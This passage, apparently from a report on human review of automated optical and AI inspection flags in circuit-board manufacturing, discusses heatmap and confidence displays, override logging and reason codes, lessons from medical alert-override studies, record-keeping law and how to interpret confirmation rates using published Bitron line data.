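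The figures for wrong verdicts come from only five boards, three with false flags and two with missed defects. The improvement from 86.4% to 96.9% amounts to about half a board per worker. It is statistically significant, but the test accounts only for differences between workers. Having more workers judge the same five boards would not show whether a heatmap helps with other false flags, such as those caused by dust or a new supplier.

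The experiment also did not test whether seeing the score or a past error rate improves decisions, because both groups saw the score and neither knew how often the system was wrong.

### People who approve everything

Senoner and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude workers who approved every board. A plant with many false flags should worry about this behaviour, but only one worker at Siemens did it, and that worker had no heatmaps. The researchers also excluded one worker who performed far worse than the rest of the heatmap group and six who ran out of time. With all 56 workers included, the gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points, so the exclusions do not explain the result. Five of the six who ran out of time had no heatmaps, so heatmaps may have saved some time that the comparison of speeds missed, though six people are too few to tell.

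Approving every board was much more common when the researchers repeated the experiment online with people who had no inspection experience. Among those who finished in time, 21 people with the score (12% of that group), 21 with the score and heatmap (13%) and 27 with no AI help (16%) approved every board, even though they could earn a bonus for finding defects. Adding the heatmap made no visible difference. Online participants have less reason to care about a defect than factory workers do, so these shares are a poor guide to how often this happens in a plant.

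Excluding these people left 430 participants. Those without AI help found 53.6% of the defects, those with the score found 66.4%, and those who also had the heatmap found 77.7%. The score alone helped, but people who had only the score still missed a third of the defects, while the AI missed 7%.

### The same test with radiologists

Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in 2024 with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed a lesion. The AI flagged five of these and wrongly flagged three clear ones. Radiologists who saw only the AI's score had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, and those who also saw a heatmap had 83.8%. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, but the heatmap group wrongly saw lesions in fewer of the 43 clear X-rays, about 10 compared with about 14.

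Radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often when it was right (82.1% against 72.4% without heatmaps) but overruled it less often when it was wrong (50.8% against 57.7%). Five images are too few to establish that heatmaps caused harm. But if the pattern held at a station where most flags are wrong, inspectors would accept more false flags and scrap more good parts.

The circuit boards may have been easier to check because the workers had a picture of a good one. If the heatmap coloured a capacitor, they could compare that spot with the picture. Healthy chests vary too much for a single reference image. If this explains the results, heatmaps should help more with identical manufactured parts than with leather, timber or rough castings, where good parts vary in appearance.

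### When the highlight is in the wrong place

If a heatmap colours the wrong area, a checker can look there, find nothing wrong, clear a correct flag and release a defective part. This may happen often with some detectors. In the tests of very small defects described earlier, the areas that raised the score missed the defect in 148 of 378 alarms.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this kind of error with 30 people in a simulated chocolate factory. Each picture showed a mould of 81 bars, and participants had up to five seconds to decide whether any were faulty. In the AI-assisted trials, a message before each picture gave the AI's verdict, and in half of these trials a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes themselves to control how often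 each kind of error occurred.

Overall, the boxes reduced participants' errors from 14.3% of moulds to 8.7% and their time from 1.9 seconds to 1.6. But when the box marked a good bar and the fault was elsewhere, participants did worse than without a box. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the actual fault less often. The overall benefit therefore depended on most boxes being right (42 were correctly placed and 9 were misplaced), and a less precise system could have made performance worse overall.

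Müller and colleagues describe similar findings from mammography, where marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that patients with cancer were healthy. In another study, complete circles around suspected tumours helped people find tumours inside the circles more than broken outlines did, but made them more likely to miss tumours outside. A more noticeable mark therefore causes more missed tumours when it is misplaced.

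Many experiments have found no benefit from explanations. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps (heatmaps of what influenced a model), reports that the maps quite often made no difference to performance or even worsened it. Benefits were rarer when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on hiring decisions with 1,403 students and personnel staff, in which explanations did not protect participants from wrong advice.

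For a plant that inspects similar boards, the Siemens result deserves more weight than these averages because it comes from experienced workers doing their usual task. A plant where most flags are false would still need to try heatmaps on its own false flags before relying on that result.

Trust ratings would be a poor way to judge such a trial. Siemens workers rated their trust in the AI at 4.9 out of 7 without heatmaps and 5.0 with them, although their decisions differed greatly. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) likewise found that explanations helped exhibition visitors make better decisions in a mushroom-picking game but had no significant effect on their trust.

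### Confidence and stated accuracy

The evidence on showing a system's confidence is weaker than the evidence on heatmaps, and it comes from outside factories. A confidence display could help checkers focus on the parts where the system's confidence is lowest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, found 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or uncertainty displays, with both good and bad effects. Because that count combines the two, it can't show whether displaying confidence alone helps.

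Telling people how accurate a system has been does not ensure that they use its advice well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. If the AI's record held, they could have reached about 76% by copying its answer every time. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, though they had become more confident.

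The reported statistics imply that the experiment had only about 27 participants. All of them knew the AI's record, so the experiment can't show whether knowing it helped them. But it suggests that people may give a system's advice too little weight even when they know its record.

Participants who were surer of their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting one from the AI. Each additional point of confidence reduced the odds of switching by about 42%. This is sensible if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an experiment with about 300 people, found that it was a moderately good guide, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two. A plant could therefore ask operators how sure they are and send the parts they are unsure about to a quality engineer, though operators would still make some wrong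 decisions with high confidence.

The accuracy figure that suppliers usually quote is especially misleading at an inspection station. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* defines stated accuracy as a model's accuracy on data it has not seen, usually a test set. In the running example, only 19% of the system's flags are right, but an operator who hears that it is "98% accurate" may trust its flags over their own judgment and scrap good parts. Showing operators the share of similar flags that proved right would be more useful.

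### Graded flags

A graded flag reports confidence in two or more levels, such as red for a probable defect and amber for a possible one. The reliability table in the previous section shows how useful this could be. Suppose the 200 of its 1,000 flags with a stated probability of at least 60% were red and the other 800 were amber. Of the red flags, 120 would be real defects, compared with only 70 of the amber ones.

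The checker should then require a different amount of evidence for each colour. When a flag is red, the odds that the part is defective start at 3 to 2. At the earlier prices of $50 for a scrapped part and $500 for an escape, the checker should release the part only if what they see is at least 15 times as common on good parts as on defective ones. When a flag is amber, the odds of a defect start at about 1 to 10, so slight evidence in either direction is enough to decide.

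If a checker were as skilled as the careful one in the earlier examples (a d′ of 3.3), their mistakes would cost about $6,000 per 1,000 flags with a single type of flag and the best single criterion. With the best criterion for each colour, they would cost about $4,800. This assumes that the checker notices things the score does not already reflect. The gain will be smaller if the checker and the score both rely on the same blurred image.

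Amber flags could also cost far more than they save. If checkers took amber to mean "probably fine" and cleared all 800 without looking, they would release 70 defective parts, at a cost of $35,000. Skipping just one amber flag in 20 would cancel the benefit of using two colours. A plant that introduces graded flags therefore has to make sure people still examine the lower grade, where they will find the most false flags.

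### Should supervisors see the past error rate?

The case for showing a past error rate is strongest for supervisors, because many of their decisions affect hundreds of flags at once. They decide how many people work at the station, how long a check may take and which flags need a second opinion. Without a count, they rely on complaints and memory. Both are likely to exaggerate how often flags are false, because operators see false flags all day, while an escaped defect may turn up weeks later at a customer's site.

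One objection to showing a high error rate is that a supervisor who reads that 81% of flags are wrong may tell operators to stop checking them. With 1,000 flags, clearing them all unchecked would save $5,000 in checks but release 190 defective parts, at a cost of $95,000. A $5 check pays for itself once 1% of flagged parts are defective, so checking can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong.

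Hiding the rate would not solve this problem, because operators who clear four flags in five already know that most are wrong and will tell their supervisor. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students who could check alarms generally kept checking them unless they also had too much other work. The main danger is therefore that a supervisor responds to a high error rate by cutting the time for each check or giving the checker other work. The rate should be shown, but in a form that makes clear what would be lost by either change.

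**Rates for each type of flag** are one way to do this. In this invented example, the same 1,000 flags fall into three types:

| Type of flag | Flags | Real defects | Cost of checking all | Cost of clearing all unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solder bridge | 200 | 120 (60%) | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Shifted component | 400 | 66 (16.5%) | $2,000 | $33,000 |
| Misread character | 400 | 4 (1%) | $2,000 | $2,000 |

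If checks catch every defect, clearing all flags without checking them would be disastrous for solder bridges but make no financial difference for misread characters. A supervisor can therefore use the separate rates to see where time might be saved. But the rate for misread characters is based on only four defects in 400 flags. The true share could be as high as 2.5%, in which case checking these flags would save two and a half times what it costs. Operators could also use the separate rates to work out which flags they can skip with little risk of being caught, so the rates should not be treated as permission to skip checks.

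**Judging before seeing the AI's opinion** reduces the AI's influence on the checker. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of AI help with eight sleep specialists. They marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings, either with AI help from the start or using it only to check their finished work. Their counts were more accurate when they used the AI as a later check. Used this way, a transparent version with explanations and confidence scores improved median accuracy for individual events by about 30% compared with an unexplained version. But the later check took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start.

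The sample was only eight people, and one of the two standards for judging their work had also been used to train the AI, so it favoured people who agreed with the AI. The method would also need to change for a factory, because an operator at the manual inspection station already knows that the machine has flagged the board, and would waste time searching the whole board when the machine can show where the fault is.

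A compromise is to show the operator the suspect joint beside a good one, ask for a verdict, and only then reveal the probability and the past error rate. If the operator and the AI strongly disagree, the part goes to a quality engineer. If the extra step takes five seconds and a two-minute check costs $5, the step would cost about $50 for the 246 flags in the running example, not counting the engineer's time. It would pay for itself by preventing one escape in every ten batches. The operator would also make the first decision without knowing the past error rate.

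**Showing the cost of an escape** addresses the mistake in the supervisor's reasoning most directly. A screen could show that 31 of the last 200 similar flags were real, that a check costs $5, and that clearing such a flag without a check costs $77.50 on average. None of the experiments above tested a display like this. The display would also need an estimate of the cost of an escape, which a plant may know only roughly.

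Emphasizing the consequences of misses can also make people too cautious. Senoner and colleagues suggest that their radiologists were conservative because missing a lesion has serious consequences, and the group without heatmaps did report lesions in about a third of clear X-rays. For the careful checker in the running example, a moderate shift towards rejection saves money. But if the shift were so large that the checker scrapped about 50 of the 199 good parts, the cost per batch would be about $4,900, slightly more than with no shift.

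Separate rates combined with costs look like the best choice for a supervisor's screen because they bear directly on staffing and time. Operators would benefit more from a clear image and a measurement, with the rate hidden until they have made a first judgement. A plant can test this by alternating two displays between comparable shifts and measuring the share of defective parts at the station that people catch under each. It would need about 200 defective parts under each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 90% to 80%. In the running example, that means about 42,000 parts for each display. A busy line could finish the test within weeks, but a small workshop might need years.

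## What to record when a flag is overridden

To compare two displays, or count how many flags of one kind were real, a plant needs a record of each decision at the station. A press of the "false call" button shows that somebody released the board, but not what the operator saw on the screen, which software version flagged the board, or whether anyone found a defect later.

### A sample record

Suppose an AOI machine measures a capacitor's shift as 0.24 mm against a limit of 0.20 mm. The operator can't judge the shift by eye and holds the board, and a quality engineer then measures it and releases it. A complete record of this invented case might look like this:

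| Field | Entry | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Part and flag | Board 0952, capacitor C14, flag 1 of 2 | Linking the decision to later tests and returns |
| Image | Original photograph, without markings | A second opinion from someone who doesn't know the first |
| Software | Model 4.2, limits file 18 | Separating flags from different versions |
| Score as displayed | "Shifted 0.24 mm, limit 0.20 mm" | Finding out whether the display misled people |
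| Verdicts | Machine: fail. Operator: hold. Engineer: release | Seeing who disagreed with whom |
| Person and role | Operator 14, quality engineer 3 | Checking authority, and tracing other parts the same person released |
| Time | Opened 10:42:07, held 10:42:31, released 10:58:12 | Spotting decisions too fast for a proper look |
| Override class | Borderline part, released after measurement | Checking that the evidence was of the right kind |
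| Evidence | 0.23 mm under the measuring microscope | Repeating the check |
| Reason code | Limit wrong or outdated | Counting similar cases |
| Reason in words | "Drawing F allows 0.25. Machine still has 0.20 from drawing E." | Correcting the fault |
| Outcome | Second measurement next day: 0.23 mm, conforms | Judging whether the release was right |

The software entry needs to identify the limits as well as the model. Pfab and Rothering note that acceptable values can change as engineers improve the process. If an engineer corrects a limit to 0.25 mm in June, the machine will pass boards it would have flagged in May. Without the version number in the log, the operators who released the May boards could look careless.

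The log must record the confidence score displayed when the operator made the decision. Recalibrating or updating the software can change the score, so rerunning the image later may not reproduce it. An investigator who wants to know why an operator scrapped a good part needs the score that the operator saw.

Keeping every verdict also shows how the operator and the machine disagreed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for human review of AI agents' work, recommends storing the original output, the person's change and the result. An optional marker records whether the person refined the decision or replaced it with a different one. For example, an operator who relabels a "shifted component" as a "solder bridge" and still rejects the board has corrected the machine's description but agreed with its verdict. A log that counts this as a cleared flag will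 overstate how often the machine flags good boards.

The outcome is usually blank on the day of the override, because quality problems often emerge later in production or afterwards, as Oppermann and colleagues point out. A blank must not count as "good". The careful checker in the running example releases about 200 parts per batch, of which nearly five are defective. If only two of the five have been found after a month, a plant that counts blanks as good will calculate the share of wrong releases as 1% instead of 2.4%. The entry should also include the source of the outcome, because some sources are weaker evidence than others. A badly shifted capacitor can work for years, so the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that the part met its specification.

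Flags that operators confirm need the same record. Otherwise nobody can work out the override rate or compare the parts operators released with the ones they rejected.

### Reasons, justifications and causes

A reason is the observation or belief that led a person to a verdict. A justification is an argument, made afterwards, that the verdict was acceptable. A cause is whatever an investigation finds to have produced the fault or the false flag.

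A case from the trade publication I-Connect007 shows why they differ. An inspection machine flagged solder paste on a circuit board before the components went on. The operator did not fully address the flag and let the board continue, and a second inspection after soldering found a bridge, an unwanted connection between joints. Analysis showed that material near the pads had lifted the stencil, the metal mask through which the printer applies the paste, letting paste squeeze underneath.

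The lifted stencil was the cause, and the operator could hardly have seen it from the station. The article doesn't give the operator's reason. The operator may have thought the paste looked like a harmless smear, which would be an honest reason, though wrong. If the operator had argued the next day that such boards usually pass, that would be a justification.

A plant needs to record both the operator's reason for the override and the cause of the defect because they lead to different remedies. In this case, the improvement plan included a complaint to the manufacturer and instructions for operators on this type of contamination. The engineer should add the cause as a new dated entry and leave the operator's entry unchanged. If "stencil lifted" replaces "looked like a smear", the log no longer shows that operators misread excess paste.

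Recording the reason when overriding a flag makes it easier to distinguish from a justification made up later. US rules for food manufacturers, in eCFR's *General requirements applying to records*, require staff to create records "concurrently with performance of the activity documented" and to include the actual values observed. Even then, an operator in a hurry may press the nearest code instead of the one for the real reason.

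Operators also should not have to guess at causes. Vorne, which sells production-monitoring equipment, warns in *Optimizing Downtime Reasons* that very few operators can consistently identify why a machine stopped. It recommends recording symptoms, such as a material jam. For a flag, the equivalent is what the operator can see or measure on the part.

### Five reason codes

A short list could look like this:

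| Code | When it applies | What happens to the part |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the part | The suspected fault appears in the image or the AI's marking, but not on the part itself | The operator releases it |
| Allowed variation | The mark is real, and the specification permits it | The operator releases it if a look settles the question; otherwise somebody measures it |
| Limit wrong or outdated | The machine's limit, or the specification itself, seems wrong | It waits while an engineer checks the current drawing |
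| Real defect, concession | The part fails its specification, and someone with authority has accepted it | It leaves only with a concession number |
| Unsure | The person can't tell | It goes to a quality engineer |

Buttons for the five codes can replace a single "false call" button for ending the check, so the operator gives a reason without an extra keystroke.

Some cases are harder to code than the table suggests. For example, the camera may flag a white residue that the operator then wipes off. "Not on the part" is the wrong code, because the residue was there when the camera photographed it. If the specification permits the residue, the code is "allowed variation". If it doesn't, wiping the board is rework, and the flag was correct.

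The shifted capacitor needs no concession because the current drawing allows 0.25 mm. If the drawing still said 0.20 mm and the engineers only thought that too strict, the part would need one, so "limit wrong or outdated" should never be enough on its own to release a part. The operator was still right to hold the board, because the machine's measurement can be off by up to 0.02 mm and its reading of 0.24 mm could mean a true shift of 0.26 mm, above the limit.

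If the AI flags a joint that looks normal both on the screen and on the board, the code "not on the part" fits, and engineers can later use the stored image to tell whether dust on the lens or a model error caused the flag. But if the suspected fault is a hollow space inside the solder, looking at the surface can't rule it out, so the right code is "unsure".

A board may have glare on one joint and a real shift on another. A single code for the whole board would hide one of them, so each flag needs its own record.

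The most awkward case is when an operator clears a flag because "it always does that". None of the codes fits, because the operator is relying on past errors rather than an observation of this part. The operator should look again or press "unsure", but will probably press "not on the part". No list of codes can prevent this, though the time entry may reveal it.

### What people enter when asked for a reason

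No published factory study appears to examine the reasons inspectors log when they override a flag. The nearest factory evidence concerns machine stoppages and other lost production. *Analysis of Critical Factors for Automatic Measurement of OEE* (Hedman, Subramaniyan and Almström) found that almost half of the recorded losses in equipment efficiency could not be classified, because the categories were missing or badly described.

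Medicine has much more evidence. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as two drugs that may interact, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts, sometimes with a reason. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals. The software required doctors to type a reason when overriding the most serious alerts, but 53% of those overrides had none, possibly because the system accepted a press of the space bar. Two pharmacists judged the reason useful in only 20% of those overrides, or 43% of the ones where the doctor had written anything.

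Doctors often wrote that the patient had been taking the combination. The pharmacists generally rated this comment as useless unless the doctor added that the patient had tolerated it. In a factory, an override reason such as "It always does that" has the same weakness. The software also prompted doctors for one comment per prescribing session and attached it to every alert in that session, so some alerts were logged with a reason meant for a different alert.

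An override with no recorded reason may still be correct. The same article cites earlier research in which experts reviewed the medical records and found about 96% of overrides appropriate. The doctors may have seen no point in explaining what was obvious to them.

A reason can also be clear and wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) tested the medical code closest to "not on the part". Doctors and other staff in a hospital's intensive care units could override an alert without explanation or choose one of six codes. They chose "Inaccurate warning" in 268 of 26,501 overrides, about 1%. Reviewers then checked the patients' records for the 93 of these that involved doses, allergies or drug interactions:

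| Type of alert | Overrides coded "Inaccurate warning" | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| All three | 93 | 61 (66%) |

The code was usually right for allergies and never right for interactions. Fifteen cases is a small sample, and the reviewers counted an interaction alert as accurate if it described any real risk, however rare. Some doctors may have used the code to mean that the warning was unhelpful. Operators could do the same by pressing "not on the part" for a scratch they consider harmless. A plant should therefore check each code against the parts separately for each type of flag, since an average of 66% would have hidden the difference here.

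*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found that three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of overrides at ten sites: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. That breakdown doesn't carry over to factories. A promise to monitor can't be true or false when the doctor makes it, and "benefit outweighs risk" accepts that the alert is correct, much like a concession. An inspector who clears a flag makes a claim about a part, which somebody can check by measuring the part the same day. Inspectors' reasons should therefore be easier to check, though nobody has shown that they are more accurate.

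The ways hospital staff avoid explaining an override probably carry over to manufacturing, because they have more to do with busy people filling in forms than with medicine. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that at two Saudi hospitals, 38% of overrides had no reason recorded and 43% had "physician approved override", which identifies who agreed but not why. Staff typed their own reason in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

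Long lists of reasons don't solve the problem. The ten sites in the 2020 study offered between 3 and 100 reasons each, some of them irrelevant to drug interactions. An "other" option doesn't solve it either. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care, doctors chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but explained only 18 of those choices. "Unsure" is a better last option for a factory because choosing it holds the part for an engineer.

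### Codes or comments, optional or compulsory

Codes are easy to count, but they cover only the problems that their designers expected. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, examined 120 alert rules at an American hospital group, each with at least ten typed comments. They found that 62 were broken and another 13 could be improved. One rule warned that patients on a heart drug had low potassium or no recent test. Doctors complained that the potassium level was there and normal. The rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

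A code for that fault would have been hard to write in advance. The tone of the comments helped to find faulty rules, but the number of comments didn't. When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by their share of irritated comments, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with an average of 12 or 13 in a random 20. The study left out rules with few comments, so it can't show how many faults nobody complained about.

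A factory can record both a code and a comment for each override. In the intensive care study, the software did not let doctors add a comment once they had chosen a code, so they could not explain what was inaccurate. At the station, a comment such as "glare again, left lamp" could save an engineer hours.

A compulsory code adds almost no work if selecting it also releases the part. If a compulsory sentence takes 30 seconds to write, the 200 releases in a batch would take 100 minutes, worth $250 at the earlier rate of $5 for two minutes, and the medical studies suggest that many of the sentences would be useless. A plant could require a sentence only for a doubtful limit or a concession, plus a random one in 20 of the other releases. The random sample would cost about $12.50 per batch.

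Operators will stop writing comments if nobody reads them. An article in Quality Digest, a trade magazine, warns that feedback from inspectors "must not disappear into a comment field". The hospital group that Aaron and colleagues studied now sends all of the previous day's comments to the team that maintains its alerts. The comments average only 25 characters, so reading them all is practical.

### Legal rules on records

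The strictest rules apply to medicines and medical devices. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), covers electronic records that FDA regulations require. It may apply to a plant that makes boards for pacemakers, but not to one that makes boards for games consoles.

The eCFR text of Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of every operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. It does not require a reason for a change, but the change must not obscure what was recorded before. In a blog post for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, Buta calls the clause one of the most under-implemented requirements for regulated computer systems and says that many teams only log who changed what and when. If pressing "false call" replaces "fail" with "pass" in the database and the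 original result is lost, the system breaks the rule even if it records the operator's name.

Annex 11 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for medicines covers computerised systems. *Audit Trail Review required before Each Batch Release?* quotes its clause 9, under which manufacturers should consider, based on risk, building in an audit trail, should document the reason for any change or deletion of relevant data, and should review the trail regularly. According to *Content of an Audit Trail / Must an Audit Trail be printable?*, the trail should include who made the change, when and how, with the original value, the new value and the reason. According to *Audit Trail Review by the QP*, inspectors may treat a missing reason as a deficiency if the system can record reasons.

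Clearing a flag plainly counts as changing data if the operator's decision overwrites the machine's result. If the system keeps both, the operator has arguably only added an entry. A manufacturer would be safer recording the reason in both cases. Any later correction to a reason code is a change that needs its own explanation.

Annex 11 is being revised. Consultation on the new version closed in October 2025, and the Irish medicines regulator still listed it as a draft in May 2026 (HPRA, 2026).

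The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the company using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These articles do not require anyone to record why a person overrode a flag. Most inspection cameras are probably not high-risk, so these requirements will rarely apply to them.

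### The log as a record of workers

A log of overrides also shows how fast each person works and how often others disagree with them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an entry is personal data if the plant can link it to a worker, even if the screen shows only "operator 14". The employer has to define the log's purposes in advance, so a plant that introduced it to improve its cameras can't simply reuse it to set bonuses. The employer also has to collect only the data those purposes require and limit how long it keeps entries in a form that identifies people.

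A German plant with a works council, which represents the company's employees, also generally needs the council's agreement to keep a log with operator numbers and times. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices meant to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. American law has no equivalent to works councils.

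Using the log to rate individuals also has a practical drawback. Operators choose the reason codes themselves, so they have a motive to avoid any code that could hurt their rating, and a false code is hard to disprove once the part has gone. Suppose a plant ranks operators by how seldom they press "unsure", and the careful checker instead codes half of the 40 or so borderline parts in a batch as "not on the part". The plant would lose about half the benefit of having an engineer review those parts. The log would also contain about 20 misleading entries about the camera, and someone might spend a day looking for dust that didn't exist.

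No factory experiment seems to have tested how much individual ratings lead workers to record false reasons. In the medical studies, doctors left out reasons or typed nonsense even in systems whose main purpose was not to rate them, which suggests that ratings aren't the only problem. Ending individual ratings would remove one motive for false reasons, but workers would still be in a hurry.

A plant must be able to trace flags that were cleared unsafely. If a customer returns one of the 40 boards that the rushed operator cleared in the earlier case, the plant has to find the other 39 quickly. To do that, it needs the operator's identity, the times and the board numbers. In a regulated plant, removing the operator's name from the audit trail would also break the rules on recording who did what.

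A plant can meet most of both demands by restricting who sees the names, because tracing a batch of boards does not require a monthly ranking of operators. The full record keeps the operator's identity, while routine reports show results by product and station. A manager may look up the identity only after certain events, such as an escaped defect or a burst of clearances too fast for anyone to have looked at the parts. A works council can agree on the list of these events in advance. Reports by shift need care because, if only one person works at the station at night, the night-shift figure is that person's rating.

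Disciplinary rules should distinguish an honest mistake from an entry made without looking. A fast entry is evidence that the operator didn't look, but not proof. If glare appears in the same place on 40 boards, an experienced operator may need only a second or two for each, so the manager should ask what happened before drawing a conclusion.

These choices are more pressing when software also checks the operators' decisions. Goepel's *Reliable failure detection and economical use of AOI*, a page from a maker of inspection machines, advertises an AI Advisor that can oversee the classifications people make at the verification station. If such software shows the operator a disagreement while the board is still at the station, it can keep a defect from getting through without rating anyone. If it sends the supervisor a monthly count of each operator's disagreements, the plant is using AI to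 evaluate its workers, and the high-risk rules, including those on logs, could apply.

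## What override logs show about the system and about the people

A supervisor reading a month of override records will probably look first at the share of flags that people confirmed. That share depends on both the inspection system and the checkers, so a change in one can hide a change in the other.

### One confirmation rate, two explanations

In the notation used earlier for a checker's accuracy, q is the share of flags that are real, and h and r are the shares of real and false flags that the checker confirms. Then

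share of flags confirmed = qh + (1 − q)r.

Suppose the checker confirms 2% of false flags (r = 2%). If 19% of flags are real and the checker confirms 90% of those, a log of 1,000 flags will contain about 187 confirmations. If 35% of flags are real and the checker confirms only half of those, the log will contain about 188.

The first plant has a poor detector and a careful checker, who releases 19 defective parts. The second has a better detector, or a line with more defects, and a careless checker, who releases 175. At $500 per defective part released, the second checker's mistakes cost $78,000 more, but the confirmation rate doesn't show this.

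A longer log doesn't help. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, credit the statistician Bross with showing in 1954 that counts of yes-or-no verdicts contain no information about how often the verdicts are wrong. They also show that each explanation has a mirror image, with real and false flags swapped, that fits the counts equally well. The first plant's confirmation rate would still be 18.7% if 81% of its flags were real and its checker confirmed 2% of the real ones and 90% of the false ones. A plant can rule out this version by assuming that its checkers confirm real defects more often than false flags, but that assumption doesn't distinguish between the two plants above.

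The usual remedy, which Swartz and colleagues trace to Tenenbein in 1972, is to classify some of the items a second time with a method that makes no errors. They warn that such a method may not exist or may cost too much. If a plant can measure h and r in this way, it can solve the equation for the detector:

q = (share of flags confirmed − r) ÷ (h − r).

Even a small second check would be enough for the two plants. An accurate re-inspection of 100 cleared parts from each would find about two defective parts in the first plant and about 22 in the second.

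### The Bitron data

Few factories publish their verdicts, but the electronics manufacturer Bitron supplied nine days of records from a circuit-board line for a data challenge at a 2022 engineering conference. The line, described earlier, used conventional optical inspection, and a microscope check there can add the label "False Scrap".

In *Prediction of Production Line Status for Printed Circuit Boards*, Tang, Tian and colleagues count 1,969,523 components, of which the AOI machine flagged 27,514, or 1.4%. The first operator labelled 27,093 of these "Good" and 412 "Bad", confirming about 1.5% of the flags. Only the components labelled "Bad" went to a second operator. In *Application of Machine Learning Methods to Predict the Quality*, Schmidt, Dingeldein and colleagues found that 347 of the 412 had a settled second label. The second operator labelled 225 of these "NotPossibleToRepair" and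 122, or 35%, "FalseScrap". The remaining 65 had no settled label, so the final share of false scrap could be from 30% to 45%.

The 35% is the share of the first operator's rejections that the second operator reversed, not the first operator's error rate. If the same proportion holds for all 412 rejections, the first operator wrongly rejected about 145 good components out of more than 27,000, so r is only about 0.5%.

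Even the 145 may be too high. The second operator used a microscope and could see more than the first, but knew that the first had already rejected the part. The meaning of the label "False Scrap" is also unclear. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* says it means that there was no defect. *A Novel Methodology for Health Assessment in Printed Circuit Boards*, by Taco, Gore and colleagues, describes these boards as ones that should not be scrapped, which could include boards with a repairable defect. The data have no separate label for repairable defects. If some of the 122 were repairable, the first operator was right to confirm those flags.

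The larger gap concerns the 27,093 components that the first operator cleared. Nobody examined them again, and the data contain no later tests or customer returns. The records can therefore reveal a good component that the first operator rejected, but never a defective one that the operator released. This table assumes that about 267 of the 412 rejections were correct, which is the same proportion as among the 347:

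| Defective components among those cleared | Share of flags that were real | Real defects that the first operator confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% |
| 30 (0.1%) | 1.1% | 90% |
| 135 (0.5%) | 1.5% | 66% |
| 271 (1%) | 2.0% | 50% |

All four rows fit the published counts equally well. The first operator may have caught every defect the machine found, or only half.

The records can reveal false scrap, which costs less than escapes. At the earlier prices, scrapping 145 good boards would cost $7,250, while releasing 135 defective ones would cost $67,500. A supervisor who sees only the 35% might tell the first operator to reject less often. False scrap would then fall and escapes would probably rise, but the records would show only the drop in false scrap.

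### Pins, components and boards

*Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* gives different figures for the same line. It reports that the first operator confirmed 4.0% of flags, and that nearly 20% of those turned out not to be defective. Most of the difference arises because this paper counts pins, the metal contacts that join a component to the board, and one component can have up to 49.

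A badly placed component often has several flagged pins, while a false flag usually involves only one. The machine made 31,617 entries for the 27,514 flagged components. If 4.0% of the entries were confirmed flags, rejected components had about three entries each and cleared ones about 1.1. Counting entries instead of components therefore gives rejected components more weight and raises the confirmation rate from 1.5% to 4.0% for the same operator decisions.

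The share of false scrap moves the other way. Schmidt and colleagues list 139 entries for the 122 false-scrap components and 995 for the 225 that were beyond repair, so false scrap made up 12% of the settled rejections by entry, compared with 35% by component. Neither figure matches the "nearly 20%". That calculation may have counted entries that still had no second label as false scrap. Adding about 130 of these to the 139 would bring the share to 21% of the total.

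The line made about 15,400 boards, so the machine flagged nearly two components per board on average. A manager who hears that the machine flags 1.4% of components may be surprised that most boards wait at the station.

A log should use the same unit that people use when they make decisions. If an operator clears components one by one, the confirmation rate should be per component. If one bad component sends the whole board to scrap, the cost of false scrap should be per board. Readers can learn nothing about the operators by comparing one plant's 4.0% with another plant's 1.5% unless both plants counted the same thing.

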